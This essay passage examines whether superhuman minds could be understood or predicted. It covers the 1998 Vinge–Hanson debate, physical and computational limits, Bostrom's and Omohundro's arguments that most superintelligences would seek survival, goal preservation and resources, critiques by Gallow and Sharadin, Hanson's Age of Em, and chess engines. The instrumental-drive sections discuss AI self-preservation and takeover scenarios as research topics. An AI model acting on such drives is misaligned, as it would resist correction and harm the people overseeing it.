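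This is a good answer to Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism. Dogs cannot do long division, but that does not make long division magic. McGinn's example is less convincing as evidence that humans have reached a limit. A problem that people have not yet solved may be impossible for them or just hard. People can also state the problem of consciousness, whereas no dog can state a problem in long division.

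Even if McGinn is right, the strong claim does not follow. Anaesthetists cannot explain how the brain produces consciousness, but they can switch off a patient's consciousness for an operation and restore it afterwards. Similarly, superhuman minds might have some ideas we could not grasp, but we might still understand or predict much of what they did.

### Vinge's answer

Vinge took Hanson to mean that any creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He wrote that he had no "killer argument" against this, only some points that gave him the opposite intuition. He admitted that several of these points depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like, and in particular on analogies with distributed systems. A distributed system runs on many computers at once, and its parts can start, stop or move between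 machines.

On the list, Hanson quoted Vinge's suggestion that higher technologies might make possible "styles of cognition" radically different from ours. Sullivan noticed that Vinge had also mentioned corporations and bacterial conjugation, in which one bacterium transfers genes directly to another. Conjugation suggests one way explanation might fail. People usually have to describe or demonstrate a skill before others can learn it. If superhuman minds could transfer a skill directly, they would not need to explain it to one another, so there might be no explanation for a human to read.

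These are good reasons to expect superhuman minds to be strange, but Hanson's zoo was meant to include strange minds. Biologists have also learned a lot about bacterial conjugation, even though humans can't do it.

Vinge then moved some way towards Hanson. He wrote that over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" of superhumanity increasingly plausible, and he credited two big influences. One may have been *Metaman*, Gregory Stock's book, which treats human society and its machines as a single growing organism. On 16 September Vinge told the list that this scenario had become much more plausible to him since his 1993 essay, and that the development of fine-grained distributed systems, which have very many small parts, had also impressed him a lot.

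On the more level-headed view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. Much of human thought already happens outside awareness. Someone who spots a friend in a crowd, for example, usually can't say how they did it. Vinge imagined a creature much like a human being but with extraordinarily good "intuition", able to combine vast amounts of information unconsciously. He drew on Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which describes a mind as a large collection of simple agents. A superhuman would have a far more complicated collection, but the top agent, which made the decisions, might not seem much deeper than a person.

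People could talk with such a mind, though it might not be able to explain why it was right. Some experienced nurses can sense that a patient is about to get worse before the instruments show it. Their colleagues understand the warning even if the nurses cannot give a reason, and can count how often the nurses are right. Researchers can try to find out which signs the nurses were responding to. If superhumans were like this, the strong claim would fail for the part of the mind that people dealt with. The mild claim could still be true, because many of the mind's discoveries would arrive without reasons a person could follow.

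Vinge said he was making at least the mild claim. On 7 September Hanson wrote that he was mostly convinced Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though for some reason Vinge still liked to use the word. Hanson found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable".

Hanson was right about what Vinge was prepared to defend but wrong about what he believed, because Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong claim. He had not dropped it by 2008, when he told Orban that he was probably more convinced than most people that we cannot see beyond the singularity.

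Once the question of unknowability seemed settled, Hanson turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that it is very hard to envision what our descendants might become in a billion years. Vinge was suggesting that a change of that size could happen within a few years of the first superhuman minds. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although human brains had not become any faster, and that computers had become much faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that there might be a threshold of computing power that the world had not yet reached.

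Vinge did not discuss timing in detail. His message of 16 September restated the mild claim and said that it left the form of the later world entirely open. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle" and adding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. This summary leaves out the mild claim. The changes between Mark Twain's time and ours were also big, but on Vinge's account Twain could have understood them.

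### Unknowable to whom?

Hanson and Vinge both wrote about what humans could know, as if all humans were in the same position. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on where the observer is. He wrote that most people have never tried to understand how technology and society are changing, so for them the singularity has already arrived, but that research organisations might build more and more accurate models of the whole system.

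Chislenko's observation is true of prediction, but it lets things count as unknowable rather easily. Someone who has never read anything about economics will have little idea what will happen to house prices, but a few months of study would change that. The strong claim is about things that no amount of study would reveal.

Michael Lorrey argued on the list that people would never reach the singularity. As they approached it they would become more intelligent and see further, so the point at which the future became incomprehensible would keep moving away. He thought some people in 1998 already found the world of the internet incomprehensible, while those who lived in it thought of themselves as ordinary humans.

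*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* distinguishes this kind of moving prediction horizon from one with a fixed date. As progress speeds up, people can see fewer years ahead, but the horizon can still move to later dates. Suppose people in 2000 could see ten years ahead, to 2010, and people in 2020 could see only five, to 2025. The people in 2020 would see half as far ahead, but the horizon would have moved by fifteen years.

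In *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, a list member called den Otter replied to Lorrey that if the singularity is the arrival of superintelligence, it will happen at a definite time, no matter how far ahead anyone can see. Den Otter also thought Lorrey's comparison between groups of people was misleading, because they all belong to one species with the same basic traits, while a superintelligence would be completely alien. This second objection matters more for Vinge's claim. Lorrey's examples are all closer to Mark Twain than to the goldfish, because a person who has never seen a computer can learn to use one, and that person's children can learn to design them.

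Vinge answered on 19 September. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would regard the singularity as a horizon, but he gave two reasons for keeping the word "singularity". First, human minds had been flexible enough to cope with earlier horizons, but this change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human being. Second, "horizon" suggests that the same person is there before and after. An embryo becomes a child, and in a sense the child is only an enhanced embryo, but Vinge did not think "horizon" was a good description of so large a change.

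Vinge had explained the same worry to Kelly using a thimbleful of indigo dye. If you tip the dye into a bathtub of water, the water is still quite blue. If you then tip the bathwater into a swimming pool, some of the blue remains. But after enough steps, it is like pouring the thimble into the Atlantic Ocean. If a person's mind grew a millionfold, he thought, the result would resemble that person about as much as an adult resembles a fertilised egg.

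So a receding horizon would help only those who changed along with it, and Vinge doubted that they would still be the same people. Anyone who stayed as they were would depend on what an enhanced friend could explain to them. There might be a long chain of such friends, each able to understand the next, but understanding can get lost along the way. A physics student can follow a professor's lectures on relativity and explain them in terms a ten-year-old can follow, but the ten-year-old still can't do the calculations.

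## Predicting superhuman minds from physical limits and goals

An animal can predict some of what people do without understanding any of it. Finney made this point on the Extropians list in July 1998, responding to the idea that superhuman minds would be as far above us as we are above insects. He reposted the message in September for the debate on Vinge's claim.

Finney argued that insects probably understand nothing at all, so their failure to understand us is unsurprising. A fairer comparison would look at something insects can do. A butterfly finds flowers, rests and flies away from large animals. Finney treated this behaviour as a simple model of the world, and found that it often works for the few parts of human behaviour it covers. A butterfly that flees from a child with a net is right to treat the child as a threat, and lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done very well living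 alongside people. Finney thought that we might likewise reach some simple conclusions about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

However, Finney chose insects that have done well. In the 1870s, swarms of Rocky Mountain locusts ate crops across much of the American West, but nobody has found a living one since 1902. A common explanation is that settlers ploughed and irrigated the river valleys where the locusts laid their eggs. Flying away from large animals would not have protected the locusts from this. The settlers wanted to grow crops there, and most of them probably had no idea they were harming the locusts.

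Even the insects that thrive do so mainly as species rather than as individuals. Cockroaches adapted to human houses through many generations of natural selection, and they can flourish in a city although people kill most of the ones in any given kitchen. Someone trying to predict what superhuman minds will do presumably wants to be right the first time and to survive.

Gerhard Kessell-Haak, replying to Finney, preferred to compare us with caged chimpanzees. The chimpanzees can partly predict what their keepers will do inside the cage, but can't grasp the ideas behind it. A chimpanzee may know when lunch will arrive, but not that the zoo is about to send it to another city to breed.

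Hanson liked Finney's analysis but found the comparison with ants disturbing for another reason. People usually kill ants when they can, because we can't ask them for anything. If we could offer ants a cup of syrup for picking up the dust inside a chalk line, he wrote, we would love them. Software is often much less intelligent than ants, but people keep it and use it because it is easy to instruct. Hanson thought that superhuman minds would be able to tell us what they wanted. If they had no use for us, it would more likely be because we couldn't do the work, or because somebody else could do it more cheaply. That is not very reassuring, since farmers replaced horses with tractors even though horses could follow instructions.

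Unlike locusts, people can extend their senses and minds with tools, as Leitl noted in the same discussion, so they can look for dangers that their present models leave out. They can also study the limits that any mind would face.

### What no mind could do

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the debate, interpreted "unknowable" as unpredictable. He thought people could make useful predictions just by ruling out some outcomes.

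One of his examples was communication faster than light. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past. Suppose that Anna, on Earth, sends a question at twice the speed of light to Ben, whose spaceship is flying away from her at 90 per cent of the speed of light. By Anna's clock the question takes a year to arrive, and Ben is then two light-years away. Because he is moving, he measures time differently. Relativity gives his time for an event as

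t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are Anna's time and distance for the event, v is Ben's speed and c is the speed of light. Anna sends the question at time zero by both clocks. For its arrival, the top of the formula is 1 − (0.9 × 2), or −0.8, so by Ben's measure the question arrives before she sends it. If he answers at once, at twice the speed of light by his own measure, the answer reaches Anna more than five months before she asks. Nobody has seen anything like this, and Nielsen thought it very likely impossible.

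If no signal can travel faster than light, the parts of a superhuman mind spread over many stars could not communicate quickly. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so sending a message there and getting a reply would take more than eight years. But a mind that fitted inside one building could still think a million times faster than a person, and we could not use the speed of light to predict what it would think about.

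In 1982 two groups of researchers found another limit, this time in quantum mechanics. No device can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. The proof is short. Physicists measure how alike two states are by a number, s, which is 1 if the states are the same and 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart. When a machine processes the two states without outside disturbance, s stays the same. But if the machine turned each state into two copies of itself, the likeness between the two pairs would be s × s. The machine can therefore work only if

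s = s²

which is true only when s is 0 or 1. A machine could copy states from a list of perfectly distinguishable ones, but not a state that might be anything.

Under the no-cloning theorem, a superhuman eavesdropper could not copy the particles in a quantum-encrypted message without leaving traces, though it could still bribe the recipient to reveal the message. The theorem does not rule out the copying and merging selves in Vinge's 1993 essay, because a superhuman mind could copy itself if it consisted of ordinary digital information, as today's software does.

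Nielsen pointed out that the proof needed only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nobody noticed this consequence for about half a century, so people may be able to find other limits in theories they already have.

His last main example came from computer science. A circuit is a network of simple parts, each of which takes in ones and zeros and puts out a one or a zero. A computer can easily work out a circuit's final output from a full list of the parts and their connections. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the computer gets only a short set of rules for building the circuit. If each part has a name 300 binary digits long, the rules can describe up to 2³⁰⁰ parts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some of these circuits have shortcuts, but computer scientists have proved that no ordinary program can solve every case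 efficiently. Nielsen wrote that the result also covers quantum computers. No known proof covers them, but few experts expect a quantum computer to solve the problem efficiently.

A limit of this kind applies only to the hardest cases. Perfect play at chess is provably hard in the same sense if the board can be any size, but good programs still beat people on the standard board. A superhuman mind might also accept an approximate answer, or find a way to get what it wanted without solving the problem.

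Vinge recalled having suggested, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the singularity people could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure. He conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that would stay out of reach. But in his reply to Benford, he warned that some barriers people regard as immutable may be misconceptions. This objection is stronger against the physical limits than the mathematical ones, because new evidence might show that relativity fails in some situation, but it could not overturn a correct proof about what a certain kind of program can do.

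We can also know what cannot happen without knowing what will. If a family has £2,000 to spend on a holiday, we can be sure they won't spend £20,000, but to predict whether they will go to Wales or Portugal, we would need to know what they like. Nielsen admitted that the constraints he had described were arguably not so interesting, and he was not sure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions.

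### What superhuman minds might want

Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, proposed a new type of philosophy aimed at prediction. In the 1998 debate, he made some predictions about a world with superhuman minds, and each prediction depends on what those minds would want.

One prediction was that a superintelligence would colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Relativity limits how fast the sphere could grow, but whether it would grow at all depends on the superintelligence's goals. The superintelligence would have to want something that more matter or energy would help it get, and prefer expansion to the alternatives. As one alternative, Vinge suggested that superhuman minds might like the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster.

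We can partly test Bostrom's prediction by looking for signs of other civilisations. A wave of colonisation moving at half the speed of light would cross our galaxy, which is about 100,000 light-years wide, in about 200,000 years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so if other civilisations had often started such waves, one would probably have reached us by now. Astronomers have seen no sign of one. Perhaps nobody else in the galaxy has built a superintelligence, or perhaps superintelligences don't usually expand. Bostrom's prediction holds only if the first explanation is right, and we don't know which one is.

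Bostrom also thought that if several independent agents were competing, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap its drink for one it likes better. If it starts with juice, another agent could charge it a penny to swap the juice for coffee, a second penny to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for juice. It would then have the drink it started with and three pennies less. Agents that kept doing this would run out of money, so we can expect the ones that last to have more consistent preferences, however strange their thoughts are.

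We could not tell from this what they would buy. Bostrom also suspected that there might not be several competing agents, in which case this prediction would not apply. Hanson later relied on competition much more heavily when he forecast a whole society of brain emulations.

Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion was that the future might depend on the values of whoever built the first superintelligence. He expected it to have the technology to arrange the world as it liked, and he saw no reason why intelligence alone would change its basic values. In principle, a superintelligence's only goal could be to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, although it is hard to imagine why anybody would build such a machine. If the builders made no serious mistake, the superintelligence would share their values. Forecasters could therefore list the values that influential people were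 likely to hold at the time, and work out what sort of world would best satisfy each. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because once events had started along one of these tracks, they would follow it to the end.

Each step is hard. Bostrom pointed out that even if we knew a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure as possible, we might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter would produce the most. We would also need to know who would build it first, what they would value by then, and whether they would succeed in giving it those values. If we had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right about each of these, we would be right about all three only 51 per cent of the time. That would still be much better than guessing among ten possible tracks, but 80 per cent is a generous figure.

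### Goals that most minds might share

Superhuman minds would be easier to predict if they would do some of the same things whatever their values were. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that they would in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to open a bakery both have reason to save money and look after their health. Similarly, Bostrom argued, almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake) gives a superintelligence a reason to stay in existence, keep the same goals, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources.

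The argument assumes that the agent chooses its actions because they serve its final goals, and that it can get the resources without too much effort or risk. Bostrom combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defended a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. If he is right, we can't work out an agent's goals just from knowing that it is superintelligent. But his claim is only about which agents are possible, so it leaves open which goals superintelligences would usually have.

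Even if the argument works, it lets us predict fairly little. An article on the website of IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, concludes that shared sub-goals would make superintelligent AIs "slightly more predictable from a human standpoint". We might foresee that a superintelligence would try to get more computing power, but not whether it would buy, build or steal it.

There are exceptions, since an agent can reach a point where more intelligence is not worth having. Bostrom illustrated this with the sea squirt, which swims about when young until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good and then digests part of its brain, because it has less need to process information.

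Philosophers have questioned how strong the shared tendencies would be. In 2024 J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study an imaginary superintelligence with randomly chosen desires. If it has to choose once between two outcomes, it is as likely to prefer one as the other, so we can't assume that it will choose to survive. But it is more likely to make a choice that leaves it with more options later. Suppose one door leads to a single prize, and another to a room with three different prizes, of which the agent may take one. Its favourite of the four will be behind the second door three times out of four.

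Gallow found tendencies to keep options open, to preserve one's own desires, and to leave less to chance. He found no tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources. He concluded that his results gave at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

One reply is that Gallow's models contain no actions that resemble acquiring resources, so we can't use them to determine whether random desires would favour it. This is somewhat persuasive, because money is useful largely for the options it gives people. But gaining options takes time and effort. Somebody who wants only to spend this afternoon in the garden gains nothing by working overtime, and a superintelligence with an easily satisfied goal might have no use for the resources of a second planet.

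Nathaniel Sharadin, another philosopher, has argued that the case for expecting superhuman minds to share dangerous goals needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and that neither of the accounts he considers is adequate. Whether an action promotes a goal can depend on the alternatives. Saving money promotes a man's goal of opening a bakery if he would otherwise spend it on clothes, but perhaps not if he could borrow what he needs and open next week.

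Neither critic shows that superhuman minds would not want resources. A superintelligence's goals are unlikely to be picked at random, so the strength of these tendencies would depend on the goals it actually had. Bostrom's argument was attractive because it seemed to let us forecast without knowing those goals.

### Would the familiar rules still apply?

Yudkowsky's contribution to the 1998 debate challenged the assumptions behind all such forecasts. He argued that when people imagine the future, they change one thing and leave the rest of the world as it is. But the rest of the world is as it is because of evolution, the behaviour of matter on a large scale, and the ways mortals compete and cooperate. He thought none of these would survive the singularity. Superhuman designers could overrule evolution. They would not leave a basketball intact, because its particles could be used for an enormous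 amount of computing. On game theory, he asked whether there would still be limited resources, conflicting goals or even more than one agent.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this loss of foundations the simplicity barrier. He also described a complexity barrier, which arises when a process is too large or intricate for a human brain to represent. He reasoned that a brain, with only about 10¹⁴ synapses, could never comprehend the overall behaviour of a machine that needed 10¹⁸ states. But people can know a few facts about something without holding all of it in their heads. For example, anyone can tell whether a trillion-digit number is even by looking at its last digit, without memorising the rest. Yudkowsky similarly thought that the machine's observable behaviour might obey a few simple rules, and said he might even bet on it.

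Yudkowsky's objection does little to weaken Nielsen's limits. He was writing about large-scale objects such as basketballs, which superhuman minds might well take apart. If they built a computer from the particles, the particles would still obey quantum mechanics, and the computer could not do what mathematicians have proved impossible for machines of its kind.

Finney's analogy to insects is more vulnerable to objection. Cockroaches thrive because people keep building warm kitchens with food in them. Yudkowsky expected superhuman minds to rebuild the world from scratch, as a programmer with a better idea may throw out old code instead of editing it. Our models of the world might then be as little use to us as the locusts' habits were to them once the ploughs arrived.

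Bostrom's prediction about economic behaviour already assumes several competing agents, so Yudkowsky's questions show when it would fail without refuting it. The colonisation wave needs only one agent that can use more matter, and a lone agent could also have uses for more computing power. These predictions do not depend on evolution or game theory. They would fail if superhuman minds had no shortage of resources or could leave our universe for a better one. Yudkowsky gave the second possibility a moderate probability, although no known physics provides a way to leave.

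Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagreed most sharply about goals. Yudkowsky believed that moral questions have true answers, and that a superhuman mind would drop any goal it could not justify. He gave an 85 per cent chance that this was certain to happen past some level of intelligence, at least for AIs that humans could design. If so, nobody could build a superhuman AI that would permanently keep a goal such as making park benches, and we could predict little about the future from the builders' values.

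But a mind can learn that a goal has no deeper justification and still keep it. People who learn that they like sugar because a taste for it helped their ancestors survive usually still like it. Yudkowsky later changed his mind and became a prominent defender of the view that a superintelligence could have almost any goal.

In a September 1998 reply to Finney, Yudkowsky argued that humanity's fate depended on whether superhuman minds would still need atoms or care about efficiency, whether they would value human beings, and, if so, whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed atoms and did not value us, he wrote, we would be dead. If they valued us but would not force us to change, we could go on living in a simulated world until we were ready to become like them.

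Anyone can understand these questions and their possible outcomes, so the strong claim looks doubtful for this part of the superhuman world. But Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and said the arguments changed every month. He could describe the possible outcomes for us but had no settled view about which was more likely.

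## Hanson's forecast of a society of brain emulations

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson forecast the wages, cities, working hours and swearing of a society whose typical member thinks a thousand times faster than we do. Some readers of drafts objected that nobody can foresee the social changes that creatures smarter than us will make, which is the sort of objection Hanson set out to prove wrong.

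The members of this society are brain emulations, or ems. To make one, engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail and build a computer model that sends the same patterns of signals. The em would have that person's memories and habits, but people could copy it like any other file and run it faster or slower by changing the hardware.

Hanson assumed that cheap ems would arrive within roughly a century, and that other kinds of AI would then be less than halfway to human-level abilities. He also assumed that nobody would understand brains well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks to them. He then worked out what such a world would be like, using results that economists, physicists and other scientists already accept. When several possibilities seemed about equally likely, he tended to choose the easiest to analyse.

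### From copying to growth

If an em translator costs £10 a day to run and can earn £100, somebody can gain £90 a day by making another copy, so people will keep making copies. As the copies compete for work, their pay will fall to not much more than £10. If engineers had scanned only one translator, her copies might agree to hold out for more, but copies of other translators could undercut them. Hanson estimated that once 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks were available, almost all wages would fall to at most about four times the cost of running an em.

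Cheap copying would also make the economy grow faster. A simple textbook model shows why:

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here Y is output, K is the amount of machinery and buildings, and L is the number of workers. Doubling K alone raises output by only 26 per cent, because there are no extra workers to use the new machines. Doubling both K and L doubles output. At present, factories can make machines quickly, but a new worker takes about twenty years to grow up. If factories could make the computers that ems run on, K and L could grow together. Hanson thought this faster growth in the number of workers mattered much more for economic growth than how fast the ems think.

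To estimate the growth rate, Hanson asked how long today's factories and machine shops take to produce a mass of machines like the ones they contain. His answer was one to three months. He also made an estimate from history. The changes from foraging to farming and from farming to industry each sped up growth by a factor of more than fifty. He calculated that another such jump would cut the world economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to between a week and a month. For the rest of the book he assumed a doubling time of one month.

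At that rate, the economy would double 24 times in two years and become about 17 million times larger. If it doubled every three months instead, it would become only 256 times larger. The argument that growth would speed up is therefore much stronger than the argument for any particular rate.

Bryan Caplan, an economist who works with Hanson, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" in Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He expected zoning laws, shortages of natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to slow the em economy down, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replied, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, that someone could have made the same argument before farming or industry began, and that his book was mainly about what would happen once people had overcome the obstacles. This is a fair answer to the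 claim that growth could never jump again, but two earlier jumps are little evidence for estimating the size of the next one. Even if a factory could copy nearly all its machines in a month, one part that took a year to make would delay the whole copy.

### How far apart fast minds can live

Some of Hanson's results depend mainly on physics. He calculated that ems running at a thousand times human speed would need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. People take roughly a tenth of a second to react, so these ems would take a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a signal to go 15 kilometres and back. Ems further apart would notice a delay. For ems a thousand times faster again, the limit would be 15 metres.

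This calculation would work for almost any very fast minds that wanted to talk without pauses, but it doesn't show how many would want to. Hanson also expected most ems to live in a few huge, dense cities, where cooling pipes would fill about half the space. He needed economics as well to support that forecast. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, found some of this reasoning strained in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017). For example, Hanson had supported his claim about cities by citing an article on the size of Amazon's data centres. Hanson gave a better argument in his reply, *Baum on Age of Em*, where he said that traffic congestion is one of the main limits on the size of cities and that ems who met in virtual reality would cause much less of it.

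The wage forecast also assumes that governments would not limit the number of copies. If they did, as some cities limit the number of taxis, wages could stay well above the cost of hardware. Hanson accepted that strong global regulation could do this, but thought it would require a great deal of surveillance.

### Would ems keep human motives?

Many of Hanson's other forecasts depend on ems behaving like people. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, doubted that they would for long. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he noted that drugs can already suppress sexual desire or help people concentrate. He argued that employers could produce stronger versions of these effects in ems without worrying about harm to a body, and could test them on thousands of copies. He expected competition to turn ems into workers who would not fall in love.

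Hanson argued in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human habits are useful, and he thought employers would gain more by adapting them than by removing them. Workers who take breaks get more done, and workers whose minds wander can notice problems they weren't looking for. People who build good relationships with colleagues often do better than people who attend only to the task at hand.

This is convincing for an em with a long career, but Hanson expected short-lived copies, which he called spurs, to do most of the work. Many would exist for only about an hour, so they would have little reason to make friends. The em they were copied from might still need friends to stay sane and learn its job, so Hanson could be right about the originals even if Alexander is right about many of the copies.

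Caplan thought employers would not even need to change the ems, because they could copy only the most "robot-like" people, who work hard and never complain, and treat the copies as slaves. Hanson replied that the most productive people today are not like this, and that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine physical jobs. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, he added that the first people scanned would be successful volunteers, since the scan would destroy the original brain, and that they would not expect to become slaves. But he admitted that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every job in which slaves were more productive.

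Before Hanson wrote that post, the two economists had tried to find out how much of the book depended on their disagreement. Caplan checked claims from five random pages in the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and judged about 80 per cent of them wrong. Hanson did his own count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He set aside four of Caplan's 23 quotations, mostly because he thought Caplan had misread them or was arguing about a word. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63 per cent. Six of those disagreements arose because Caplan thought ems would be like robots. Without them, he would have rejected only six of the 19, or just under a third.

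Changing one assumption about motives would change Caplan's verdict on nearly a third of the claims. We cannot tell from this how accurate the book is, because no em society exists to compare it with.

### How much detail can one scenario bear?

Hanson described a single scenario in great detail, whereas professional forecasters often prefer to sketch several. Sandberg warned in his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* that extra details make a story more convincing but less likely to be true. If a book makes 100 independent predictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 1 in 38,000. Hanson knew this, and put the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand.

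However, a reader of that imaginary book could still expect about 90 of its predictions to come true. Hanson likewise expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions held, and to at least 10 per cent whether or not they held. But his predictions are not independent. If he was wrong about what ems want, he was probably wrong about their friendships, politics and religion too.

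Hanson also often assumed that competition would lead ems to adopt more efficient customs and institutions. The political scientist Henry Farrell questioned this in Washington Monthly, arguing that companies become alike at least as much through politics and a preference for others like themselves as through finding the best way to do things. He thought social science could identify the forces that limit what might happen, but not make predictions as specific as Hanson's.

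In Overcoming Bias' *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, Hanson compared his forecast to predicting the climate, which people can do much further ahead than they can predict the weather. For example, we can be confident that London will be warmer next July than next January without knowing which days it will rain. This is a good defence of his broad claims about wages and growth, but a weaker one of detailed claims such as his two pages on how ems would swear. The  comparison is also limited because climate scientists have records of many past years, while nobody has observed an em society.

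Hanson pointed to earlier forecasters who had done well, such as John Watkins, an engineer who described the twentieth century in a 1900 article. Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins expected English to lose the letters C, X and Q, for example. Alexander thought Watkins had wrongly assumed that people would adopt whatever was most efficient, and that Hanson risked making the same mistake. Hanson had better evidence in a collection of a thousand technology forecasts, which were more accurate than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead. But those forecasts were about when a technology would reach some milestone, which is easier to predict than how a whole society will live.

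### The assumption in 2026

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. In 2024 a large group of researchers published a wiring diagram of the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. Scientists would also need to know how each cell responds to the signals it receives, which a wiring diagram does not show. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure and modelling it on a computer as separate parts of the problem. Philip Shiu had already led work on a simplified model of the fly's brain that predicted which neurons would respond to the taste of sugar. This is progress, but the model is still far from a copy of a particular fly's brain, let alone a person's.

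AI that isn't copied from a brain has advanced much faster. Hanson had informally asked AI experts how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human abilities. At a constant rate, reaching human abilities would take two to four centuries in total. That estimate now looks much too long, since AI systems trained largely on text can write software and do some research. Alexander had expected AI to arrive before ems, because engineers usually build a machine before they understand the biology that does the same job. For example, they made cars without copying muscles. AI still falls short of the best people in some fields, so ems could in principle reach that level first, but this seems much less likely than it did in 2016.

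Some of Hanson's conclusions would still hold if AI came before emulations. Sandberg noted that the argument for rapid growth applies to any software that can replace human workers. The communication delay between distant minds would also be the same. Hanson's forecasts about love, religion and retirement would not hold, because he based them on how people behave.

### What the forecast means for Vinge's claim

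Vinge had discussed this kind of mind eighteen years before the book, in a message to the Extropians list of 16 September 1998. He wrote that uploads, in their "most conservative form", would give only weak superhumanity. They would think faster but would "not become much greater within themselves", and even an immortal upload would stay within the limits of its original design. To outsiders, they would still be superhuman in a sense.

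This limits what Hanson's forecast can show. Vinge expected superhumans to be unknowable because they would have thoughts we could not learn to understand, but ems would have human thoughts. If the strong claim covered minds that are merely faster than ours, Hanson would have given us good reason to reject it, because we can say something useful about how far apart such minds could live and what would happen to their wages.

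Hanson chose ems partly because they are easier to make predictions about. According to Sandberg, he had argued in an earlier paper that it is hard to say anything about a world with AI designed from scratch, while neuroscience and economics make a world of ems somewhat more predictable. In his review *The Age of Em* (Bayesian Investor, 2016), Peter McCluskey thought Hanson's book too conservative to deal with later periods in which more unusual minds might dominate. He also suggested that engineers might produce superhuman minds by tweaking emulated bonobos, and that such a world would probably be harder to analyse than Hanson's.

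The sociologist Steve Fuller suggested that ems might eventually change so much that we would be as opaque to them as other primates are to us. In *Fuller on Age of Em*, Hanson agreed that with enough change, ems could come to see us more as we see animals. He added that the age of em might last only a year or two, and that we do not know what would come next. Hanson's forecast would therefore end very soon after the first ems arrived, although that period would amount to one or two thousand years for an em running at a thousand times human speed.

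In the same 1998 message, Vinge listed the futures he thought most likely. The first was a very sudden change caused by systems of many small, distributed parts, and he did not name uploads among his top four. A mind made of such parts would not start from a human brain, so a forecaster could not assume that it would want breaks, friends or a comfortable retirement.

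## Chess and Go: what weaker players can predict and learn

No one has yet observed a superhuman mind, but machines have been beating the best human players of chess and Go for years. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go, a game in which two players compete to surround territory with black and white stones.

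Such programs are superhuman only at particular games. But unlike Hanson's ems, they did not start from a human brain, so we can use them to test what people can predict about a stronger player that works differently from humans, and what people can learn from it.

### Moves and results

Yudkowsky argued that nobody can predict every move of a much stronger player. If a club player always knew where Deep Blue would move next, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move it would make in her position. She can't play that well, so she can't predict all its moves. The engineers who built Deep Blue couldn't either, but they knew it would choose the moves it rated most likely to win, so they could be fairly confident that it would beat ordinary players.

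Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article that Yudkowsky helped to write for a reference website, names this state of mind after Vinge. As a program becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. The article explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds more intelligent than our own, which is Vinge's strong claim.

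Chess ratings show how large the difference between predicting moves and predicting results can be. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

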